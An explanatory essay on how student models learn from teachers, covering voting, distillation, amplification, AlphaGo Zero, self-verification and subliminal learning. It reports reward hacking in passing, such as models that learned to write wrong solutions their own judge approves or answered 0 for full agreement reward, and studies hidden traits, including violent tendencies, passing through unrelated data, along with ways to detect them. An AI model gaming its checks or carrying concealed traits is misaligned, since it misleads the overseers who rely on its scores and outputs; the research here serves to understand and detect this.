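A student can also improve without a filter, by pooling the work of many sources. The clearest demonstration is the chess experiment in *Transcendence*, which trained models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess site. The training data contained only the written moves, not the board, the rules or any ratings.

The researchers trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a very low temperature, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the first two reached ratings of about 1500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from. The third did not surpass its players.

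Most of the gain from this implicit majority vote came from a small number of positions, probably ones where individual players often blunder. The low temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that Stockfish ranked best from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The vote helps only if the players' mistakes differ. A player rated 1000 may often play like a stronger one and then blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. Players rated up to 1500 chose more similar moves in common positions, so their play probably contained less random error to remove. This explanation fits the theory, but three models are not enough to establish it. The researchers stress that their models only removed errors from human play and did not discover new ideas about chess.

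In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of independent errors more directly. They created 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of fictional facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on texts by all of them got more than 80% of the facts right. Each question had many possible answers, so the 20 or so experts who were right agreed with one another, while the others made many different mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among such experts would do worse than any one of them alone.

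The vote fails when real people share misconceptions, as they often do. Abreu and colleagues describe a second way for a model to surpass its sources, which works if people write more about what they know. Most text about contract law comes from lawyers, so a model that imitates typical text about contracts mostly imitates lawyers. With two experts, the method requires that the one who writes more about a topic also tends to be better on it. Forums where the least informed write the most would have the opposite effect.

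The third way is for the model to combine facts that no single source has put together. If one expert knows where a composer was born and another knows which river runs through that town, a model that has learned from both could name the river at the composer's birthplace. Like the library twins example, this comes closer to creating knowledge than voting does, because none of the experts could have answered the question.

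### Copying the style but not the accuracy

A stronger teacher does not guarantee any of these gains. In early 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters. Human raters considered about 70% of the best student's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

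On tests with known answers, however, training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations did not improve the students' factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and more of the same data sometimes made them worse. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one student produced an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. The raters were not experts in the subjects and probably missed many such errors.

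Every answer in the training data showed ChatGPT's style, but few, if any, contained a given fact, so a student could learn the style quickly without learning much of what ChatGPT knew. Narrow imitation worked much better. A student trained on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble a particular test saw its score on that test rise quickly toward ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

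These students were much weaker than current ones, but a similar imbalance still appears. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that distillation between pretraining and fine-tuning improved reasoning but weakened factual recall, compared with ordinary training on text. The larger teachers had more factual knowledge than the student, so gaps in their knowledge cannot fully explain the result.

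In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distillation raised students' average single-try scores on math problems. These scores did not exceed, on any test, the share of problems that the same student could solve at least once in 32 or more tries before distillation. Most of the gain may therefore have come from students more consistently solving problems they could already solve sometimes, although one student also got better at the hardest problems when it had many tries.

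### Two students that did better than their teachers

Recent successes tend to combine several sources of improvement. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) had three teacher models solve 817 math problems together. At each point, every teacher proposed a next step. A scoring model then estimated how likely the correct answer was, given the reasoning so far, and the system kept the four most promising partial solutions. They report that students trained on the finished solutions approached their teachers' performance and in some cases surpassed it.

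The students learned from three teachers with different strengths, and the scoring model had access to the right answers. The largest student started as a copy of one of the teachers, with all of that teacher's abilities. The result is good evidence that pooling and checking work well together, but it does not show that a student can surpass its teachers by imitation alone.

*Distill Globally, Adapt Locally* (2026) reports a student that beat its teacher, a large language model, at recommending upgrades to shoppers. The student scored 0.843 and the teacher 0.749 on a standard measure that accounts for both missed and wrong recommendations. The student found 86% of the suitable upgrades, compared with the teacher's 61%. But about 17% of the student's recommendations were wrong, compared with 3% of the teacher's, so a shopper acting on a single recommendation without checking it would do better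 to trust the teacher.

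## Amplification: training a model on its own slower, assisted answers

In amplification, the teacher is a model with extra time, copies of itself or tools, and the student is the same model without them. After training, the improved model can use the same help to produce even better answers, which become the training data for the next round. The method works as long as the student ends each round better than it began, even if it doesn't beat that teacher.

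### A ten-step problem

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The model then solves the problem

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. Now suppose three copies of the model do each step separately, and the result that at least two of them reach goes forward to the next step. If their mistakes are independent, at least two copies are right with a probability of

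3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3%,

and all ten steps come out right about 93% of the time. A student trained on these answers would be learning from much better data than the model could produce alone, although no single copy has improved.

If all three copies always make the same mistakes, voting leaves the figure at 60%. If half of the mistakes are shared and the rest are independent, voting raises it to about 76%. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so anything the model has learned wrongly affects all of them.

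### Breaking questions into parts

Some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a method for these, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. One of their examples is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person who could not judge the designs as a whole might still ask a model about the cost, usefulness and risks of each, and then weigh the answers. Four processes run at the same time:

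1. A person receives a question, asks the model a series of simpler questions, and combines its answers into a final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, so that the person does not have to do it for every question.
3. The second model and several copies of the first answer many more questions together.
4. The first model trains to give those answers directly, without the simpler questions.

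At first the model's answers are random, so the only good answers are those the person can give alone. Once the model has learned these, the person can use them as parts of answers to slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers next.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, with a simple program in place of the person. One puzzle is like predicting where a given card will be after a machine shuffles a 64-card deck in the same way up to 63 times. To find where the seventh card goes after 40 shuffles, the program asks where it goes after 20, then where a card in that new position goes after another 20. The program can work out two or three shuffles by looking up the effect of a single shuffle. Those answers let it work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

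The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of them, whereas the program had to demonstrate its part only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle.

Errors could build up in this process because each answer depends on two easier ones. If the model were 99% accurate for two or three shuffles and made no new errors when combining answers, an answer about 40 shuffles would depend on sixteen of those easier answers and be right only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). In the experiment, accuracy fell only slightly from one level of difficulty to the next.

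The puzzles suited the method because the program always split the questions correctly and looking up a single shuffle always gave the true result. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up real questions this way. If the person comparing transit systems never asks about maintenance costs, the model will learn to leave them out, and nothing else in the process would reveal the omission.

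### Search in AlphaGo Zero

In board games, the rules can expose a teacher's mistakes. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, learned to play Go from the rules alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used a neural network that estimates two things about any position: how promising each move is, and who will win. Training repeats four steps:

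1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 possible lines of play. It prefers moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network favors but the search has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network estimates who will win, and this estimate counts for or against the moves that led there.
2. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
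4. The network trains to predict both the search's choices and the winner, and the improved network guides the next searches.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the network minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and p is the probability that the network gave that move. The second part makes the fast network imitate the slow search. The first part ties both to the actual results of games.

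AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Its network alone, which picked moves without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. The student, the network, was therefore far weaker than its final teacher, the network combined with search. But it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten the European champion, and it was surely much stronger than the searches that had taught it in the first rounds.

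Silver and his co-authors also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard opening sequences and later favored new ones that professionals had not known.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, a 2017 paper on the board game Hex, combines a slow search and a fast network in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues see the goal as the main difference from their own method. A board game's goal is external, while in iterated amplification the goal lies only in how the person splits questions and combines answers. A network that misjudges a Go position will tend to lose from it, and the lost games correct the network, but nothing within the amplification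 loop similarly corrects a person who splits questions badly.

### Checking answers and finding them

Most questions have no rules that settle the answer, so developers often have the model judge its own work. This can help if the model is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. For example, it takes some trial and error to make 45 from 3, 7 and 8, but only a moment to check that (7 + 8) × 3 works. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable check could find an answer by trying candidates until one passed, so the difference between finding and checking is the effort the search takes.

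Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. They measure it as the improvement in accuracy when a model keeps only the answers it approves of. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, and its own check approves 32 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. The approved answers are then 64% right, so the gap is 24 percentage points. A student that learned to answer exactly as the approved set does would improve by 24 points, and one that learned less perfectly would improve by less. If the model always gave the same answer to a question, it would have no alternatives to choose between, and the gap would be zero.

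In the experiments on math problems, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every method of checking, even though they solved some of the problems. The gap relative to the room for improvement grew with pretraining compute, for at least some methods of checking. When a model repeatedly trained on the answers it approved, the gap shrank to about zero within a few rounds, by which point the model had learned most of what it could from its own judgments. Its answers also became less varied.

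The gap has different causes in different subjects. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational gaps, as in the puzzle above, from factual and aesthetic ones. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell whether a stated cure was right before they could name it, and when later trained on other material, they lost this ability more slowly than the ability to name the cure. But checking a fact this way relies only on recognition, so a model that has learned a false fact will probably recognize it as correct.

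When the researchers retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. Such a model would approve an outdated answer that appeared among its own attempts.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a judge picked the candidate it scored highest from up to 4,096. When its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, its picks improved quality half as much as a perfect judge's would have. This result applies to candidates that haven't been adapted to the judge. Training adapts a model's answers to the judge, so their real quality can fall while their scores keep rising. According to the paper, the only checks that stay reliable under such training are formal ones, such as running a program or applying the rules of a game.

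Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes that most comparisons of the two tasks give the model a standard to check against. A model that has to write the standard itself, for example by listing all acceptable answers to a question, is generating again and may leave out correct answers.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how self-training can help when it cannot create information the model lacks. They suggest that models have knowledge that is hard to extract, and that training a model on the answers it rates most highly makes this knowledge easier to use. They call this sharpening.

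Training a model on its own slower, assisted answers can work because a model writes one piece at a time and may miss the complete answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it begins a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A leads to three different answers equally often, so each has a probability of 20%. Method B nearly always leads to the same answer, which has a probability of 36%. A model that always takes the most probable next step will start with method A and produce one of the answers with a probability of 20%.

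A model that writes many solutions and keeps the most probable one would find the answer from method B. When Huang and colleagues did this with 50 solutions per question, accuracy often improved, as did the accuracy of models they trained on the selected solutions. If the most probable answer is wrong, the same training makes the mistake more frequent.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for majority votes. In its analysis, a full round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 3 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%, its probability rises to 67% after one round, 86% after two and 95% after three. As long as the same answer remains the majority answer, its probability approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong.

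They also trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 math problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred. It went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Training on majority answers

Trained on about 17,000 math problems with majority answers as the targets, the same model at first improved as much as it did with true answers. Later its accuracy fell while its attempts increasingly agreed with one another. He, Zuo and their co-authors varied the training settings and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, but accuracy nearly always rose and then fell. The most stable settings only delayed the fall until about 1,000 training steps.

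*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a three-billion-parameter model was trained on its own majority answers to science questions. After 846 steps, the model correctly calculated in its working that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

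A few correct answers can prevent such a collapse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own judgments of its answers and eventually learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. This did not happen when the researchers supplied the correct answers for 1% to 10% of the questions.

Training on few problems also avoided collapse in experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more did not. In one test, almost all the majority answers to the 32 problems were wrong, yet the model's scores on other math problems went up.

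This is less strange if wrong answers do harm mainly when they push the model in a common direction, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* argues. The paper compares a training step based on true answers with one in which some of the rewards are deliberately reversed. A score of 1 means the two steps point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule, so that the longest right answers counted as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as right, lowered it to 0.29. Reversing 31% by the same rule lowered it to −0.13, which means the step pointed slightly against the one based on true answers.

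### Critiques and written principles

A model can also criticize and rewrite its own answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a way to use this to make chatbots harmless. People write a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticize and revise its answers, then trains on the revisions. In a second stage, it trains on a model's judgments of which answers are less harmful. These judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness, but helpfulness labels still came from people.

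Written principles are still used in training. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, states that it plays a crucial role in their training.

The principles are an outside signal because people, not the model, chose them. But the model has to interpret them, and it may misread a principle in the same way when it writes an answer and when it criticizes that answer. *Reflect* (2026) reports that a model sometimes criticized its answers using principles it had probably learned in earlier training, such as general helpfulness, instead of the ones the researchers had given it. Rewording the instructions helped.

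### Repeating a mistake while recognizing it

Amplification often requires one copy of a model to continue work another copy has begun. An October 2026 study, *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, examined what happens when that work contains a mistake. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was a related model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 85 of the student's failed solutions to math problems the teacher could usually solve. They cut each solution off at seven points and had the teacher finish it 16 times from each point.

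Starting from scratch, the teacher solved these problems 82% of the time. When it continued from the last cut, about seven-eighths of the way through, it was right 29% of the time. The share of its attempts that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher was right at least 93% of the time when it continued from correct work, so length did not cause the drop.

The researchers then asked the teacher to list the errors in the same unfinished solutions. Another model, given the correct answers, judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. The share was about the same whether the teacher could usually reach the right answer or hardly ever could. These percentages do not show how many errors the teacher missed.

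A model seems to accept earlier work when asked to continue it, but examines it when asked to find errors. The calculation in the ten-step example assumed that one wrong step ruins the answer, and these results suggest that later steps by the same model would seldom correct the error. Extra computation would probably be better used for a separate review of the earlier steps than for having more copies of the model continue from them.

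The study used this difference to train the student. The teacher criticized each failed solution, and the student used the critique to rewrite the solution from the last error onward. The student then learned from the rewritten part without seeing the critique. Its average accuracy on six math tests was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for the standard method, in which the teacher guides the student on its failed solutions without having them rewritten. The student still scored below the teacher, which averaged 68.2%.

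Most of the benefit came from the critiques. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points when the student saw only the correct answer, and by less than one point when it saw only the critique. However, the teacher had the correct answers when it wrote its critiques, and the researchers used those answers to decide which solutions needed a critique. The method would therefore be harder to apply to questions whose answers nobody knows.

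### Does amplification create warrant?

Someone can know the rules of Go without knowing the best reply to a new opening. Working it out provides a justification that nobody had before, much as a proof justifies belief in a theorem that already followed from the axioms. On this view, amplification creates new justification whenever the extra work is sound.

The assisted teacher produces the new warrant before the student learns of the result. This fits the transmission view of testimony quite well, since the student only receives what the teacher has established. In both the shuffling puzzle and AlphaGo Zero, the student remained less reliable than the teacher it was imitating, but it became more trustworthy than its earlier self and its earlier teachers.

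The opposing view is that amplification only brings out or magnifies what was already in the model. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will give that date in most of its attempts, so a majority vote will select it, and the model will approve it on review. After training on these answers, the model will give the date more confidently, with no better evidence for it. The data-processing inequality seems to support this view, because more thinking and more copies add no information about the treaty.

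But the inequality does not cover gains from computation, such as AlphaGo Zero's, so it does not settle whether amplification has created warrant. It seems more important to ask whether the extra work would have turned out differently if the answer had been wrong. In Go it often would, because bad moves tend to lose games. But a vote among copies that share a false memory of a date gives the same result whatever the true date is, just as the father in the hospital would have said that his son was well even if he were not.

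An experiment can separate the two views by comparing the trained student with what the original model could already do with help. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, training on majority answers raised the accuracy of single answers on 500 math problems by 23.7 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, from 74.7% to 77.2%. The student had mostly learned to give in one attempt the answers that the original model could already reach by voting. Training on true answers raised single-answer accuracy by a similar amount (26.2 points) but majority accuracy by much more (9.9 points).

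Sharpening each answer separately cannot explain all of the gain from majority training. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in the set. After the model was trained on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain. The model had probably learned something from the other problems that it could use on these.

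Song and colleagues found that a model trained on answers it approves itself stops improving within a few rounds. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, kept improving through millions of games. Language models can also improve for longer if the check involves a real calculation. He, Zuo and colleagues had two Qwen3 models solve number puzzles like the one above and judge their own solutions. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the models found wrong solutions that passed, but accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising throughout. The result depended on how well a model followed instructions. The smaller model improved with only one of the two wordings tested for the checking instruction, while a version with more training in following instructions improved with both.

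## Errors and traits a student picks up from its teacher

Accuracy scores show how many mistakes a student makes, but not which ones came from its teacher. To trace a mistake, researchers can plant an error in a teacher and then look for it in a student that almost never made that error before learning from that teacher. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of language models.

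### A list that ends too early

The models had to score eight items, such as products for a shopping search, and write the results as a list. The researchers trained each teacher on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then left out the last item in 19% to 22% of their answers. The students had done so in at most one answer out of 808.

As in several self-distillation methods, the students wrote their own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, an arrangement called on-policy distillation. If q is the teacher's probability for a word and p is the student's, there are two common ways to measure how far apart the models are:

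forward KL = Σ q log(q / p)
reverse KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Forward KL and reverse KL are both sums over all possible next words. Forward KL, the distance in the standard distillation formula, gives most weight to words with high probability under the teacher, so it is large when the student gives low probability to words the teacher often produces. Reverse KL gives most weight to words with high probability under the student, so it mainly penalizes words the teacher rarely produces.

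Suppose that after the seventh item the teacher ends the list 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, and otherwise both continue it. If the student's chance of stopping doubled to 0.14%, forward KL would fall from 0.95 to 0.81, but reverse KL only from 0.218 to 0.214. Training favors changes that reduce the distance quickly, so the student is much more likely to learn the error under forward KL than under reverse KL.

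Li and colleagues calculate the size of this pull. Each time the student reaches the decision, its log-odds of stopping, log(p / (1 − p)), move by the learning rate times

forward KL: 2(q − p)
reverse KL: 2p(1 − p)(log-odds of q − log-odds of p).

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, this gives about 0.4 for forward KL and 0.008 for reverse KL. The reverse KL figure is much smaller because its formula has a factor of p, which is tiny for anything the student rarely does. If the student already stopped early 10% of the time, the figures would be much closer, at 0.20 for forward KL and 0.15 for reverse KL.

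After 42 training steps, forward KL had raised the students' rate of early-ending errors by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. The researchers found the same contrast when teachers repeated an item's ID or made either of two mistakes in database queries. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' written answers also raised the rate of early endings, by 19 to 23 points.

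The researchers then strengthened reverse KL's pull at this one decision to match forward KL's, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. In both pairs of models they tested, the student now learned the teacher's error. With Qwen3, tripling the pull raised the student's error rate to 7%. This is good evidence that the weak pull explains the difference between reverse and forward KL. The same students learned the error under forward KL, so the usual explanation of filtering, that a student drops errors it cannot represent, does not apply here.

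### When the protection fails

Reverse KL delays such an error but does not prevent it. After 210 training steps, three of eight Qwen3 students made the error about as often as their teacher, while the other five never or almost never made it. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 students and one of 24 Llama students also reached about the teacher's rate. The formula wrongly implies that none of the Qwen3 students would learn the error so soon.

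A student learns the error much faster if it already makes it occasionally. In 42 steps under reverse KL, the error rate rose about 12 points in Qwen3 students that started at 0.11%, but only one point in those that started at 0.05%. For a larger Qwen3.5 model, the threshold for this faster learning was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

A student can also pick up a rare error from its teacher while training corrects a common error of its own. The researchers prepared a student that often ran past the end of the list. Reverse KL training with the faulty teacher fixed this but raised the rate of early endings by nine points. Training with a teacher that lacked the planted error fixed it just as well and caused almost no early endings.

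Developers could easily overlook such errors. Many tests record only a model's most probable answer, which is still the complete list for a student that leaves out the last item 20% of the time. Qwen3 students passed nearly all tests of this kind even though they made the error as often as their teacher. Scores did fall for Llama and Olmo 3 students, so these tests can sometimes reveal the error, but testers have to sample several answers to each question to find it reliably.

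A student can also pick up a teacher's tendency to make errors without copying the specific error. One teacher sometimes replaced the seventh item's ID with a fixed string that belonged to no item. When trained with forward KL, the student wrote a false ID in 12% of its answers, but never the teacher's string.

All these errors depend on a single choice the researchers planted. In a math experiment with far more training, students trained with reverse KL learned their teacher's phrases no matter how rarely they had used them before, so the delay may not hold for natural habits or long training runs. Li and colleagues also did not test whether reverse KL delays students in learning rare good habits, such as admitting ignorance when most models would guess.

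### Hidden traits in unrelated data

Anyone who reads the shortened lists can see the missing item. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer that readers cannot see, which they called subliminal learning. A student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that have nothing to do with that trait. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. A model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as the wolf. This model is the teacher.
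2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. The researchers then ask it to name its favorite animal.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Subliminal Learning Is a LoRA Artifact*, and the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Models can also pick up traits more serious than a favorite animal. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes models that acquired violent tendencies from training data that never mentioned violence.

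Many kinds of text can carry a trait from teacher to student. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), teachers passed on animal preferences through lists of names and minerals, reasoning about everyday questions, and summaries of news stories. The strength of the effect varied a great deal. From news summaries, students picked up a preference for whales almost completely but did not pick up a preference for giraffes at all.

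Subliminal learning can therefore easily hide where an error came from. Suppose one developer trains a student on a teacher's number lists and another trains a student on the same teacher's news summaries. If both students then recommend the same medicine, they seem to have done so independently, because their training data had nothing in common and never mentioned medicine.

### Why a shared starting point helps

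Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. A model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, can illustrate why. Suppose its output on number lists is a + b, its preference for owls is b, and both a and b start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b to 1, which also raises the teacher's output on number lists to 1.

The student starts with both a and b at zero and trains only to match the teacher's output on number lists. Raising either number helps equally, so training raises both to 0.5. The student now likes owls half as much as its teacher does, although its training had nothing to do with owls. If its liking for owls had depended on a third number that did not affect the lists, the student would have matched the lists without coming to like owls.

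Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J describe how the imitated outputs respond to small changes in each parameter. If the teacher has not moved far, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step of size η then changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

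Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. The student's first step therefore cannot lead away from the teacher in this sense, whatever the data are about, and it leads toward the teacher if the change affects the imitated outputs at all.

The theorem covers only one small training step from a shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, and that the student may recover a smaller share of that change if the teacher has moved far. But *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that the alignment persisted in an experiment with handwritten digits. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the transfer weakens when the imitated outputs are few compared with the model's internal features, because they then carry less information about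 what changed in the teacher.

### The dispute over the cause

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a table of original parameters, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables:

W = W₀ + (α / r)BA.

Here α scales the addition, and the rank r sets the width of the narrow tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, a rank-8 addition has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

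The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a chatbot receives before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt it had trained with. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on behavior.

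Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the question. This shift slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, which then affects its answers about animals.

To test this, the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was writing numbers but kept its instruction. Its students no longer picked up the trait. When the researchers instead added the shift to a model without the instruction, students trained on its number lists did pick up the trait. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so a single direction explains much of the transfer but probably not all.

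This account also helps predict which traits a student will pick up. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the shift for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the model favor those animals, and students did not pick up these preferences either. The account also explains why the teacher and student need to share a base model, since the same trait affects number lists differently in different models.

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training and an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes a third explanation, in which the teacher is effectively a random network when it writes numbers. Under this explanation, only a student with the same random structure could recover the trait from the numbers, and shuffling them would destroy the signal.

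Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found the effect without any of these supposed requirements. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, preferences passed from teacher to student when the researchers trained all the parameters with the simplest optimizer. Preferences also passed between models that differed in starting parameters, training data, size or design, though usually much more weakly. The table compares students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models.

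| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The signal did not always depend on the order of the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chatbots had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

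In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) produced a similar effect without a biased teacher. They trained models on random numbers but skipped the ones that pushed the model away from a chosen animal, and this changed the model's stated favorite animal. The numbers that worked best varied even between models trained by the same recipe, so these links between numbers and animals seem to be accidents of each model's training.

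Subliminal learning is therefore not just an artifact of low-rank training. The evidence still suggests that the risk is greatest when teacher and student share a base model. Tang and colleagues mostly used small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language.

In their results, reverse KL also offered little protection against hidden traits. When the researchers used it with on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities for animal names may explain part of this, because the transfer dropped sharply in a related experiment that left those names out of the comparison. Li and colleagues also suggest that a trait can spread through many choices the student already makes often.

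### Looking for a trait nobody has named

A tester who checks a student only for its teacher's trait may miss a larger change in a related trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher instructed to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. They compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 tests, with teachers and students from the same base model. In 75.3% of the tests, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. In 56.4%, an answer from the same group, such as a similar color, gained more.

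Egan and colleagues have a way to search for a trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of one base model on different kinds of text from the same teacher, then compare how the parameters change. The trait should change them in much the same way each time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary, their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

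S⁻¹Δ̄.

Suppose three datasets change the parameters by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 0, 5 and 10 in the direction of a coding skill. The average change is larger for coding, but dividing each average by its variance ranks the trait far higher, at 150 compared with 0.3 for coding.

The researchers estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a model trained on a tenth dataset. This suppressed the animal preference with little or no loss of task performance. Pushing the model much further along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a tester identify the trait.

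The method always finds some direction, so a person has to decide whether that direction represents an unwanted trait. The method could also miss a trait that the teacher shows only in certain situations. The tests used one model, one form of low-rank training, and animal preferences produced by the same instruction.

Another approach is to reconstruct the teacher's instruction from its data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove that, with enough unfiltered data, no other instruction makes the teacher's replies more probable on average than the one that produced them. Their method looks for it in three stages:

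1. Training finds a string of artificial words that makes the number lists as probable as possible when it takes the place of the instruction.
2. The researchers ask the model to write out its instruction in ordinary language.
3. The method builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the lists.

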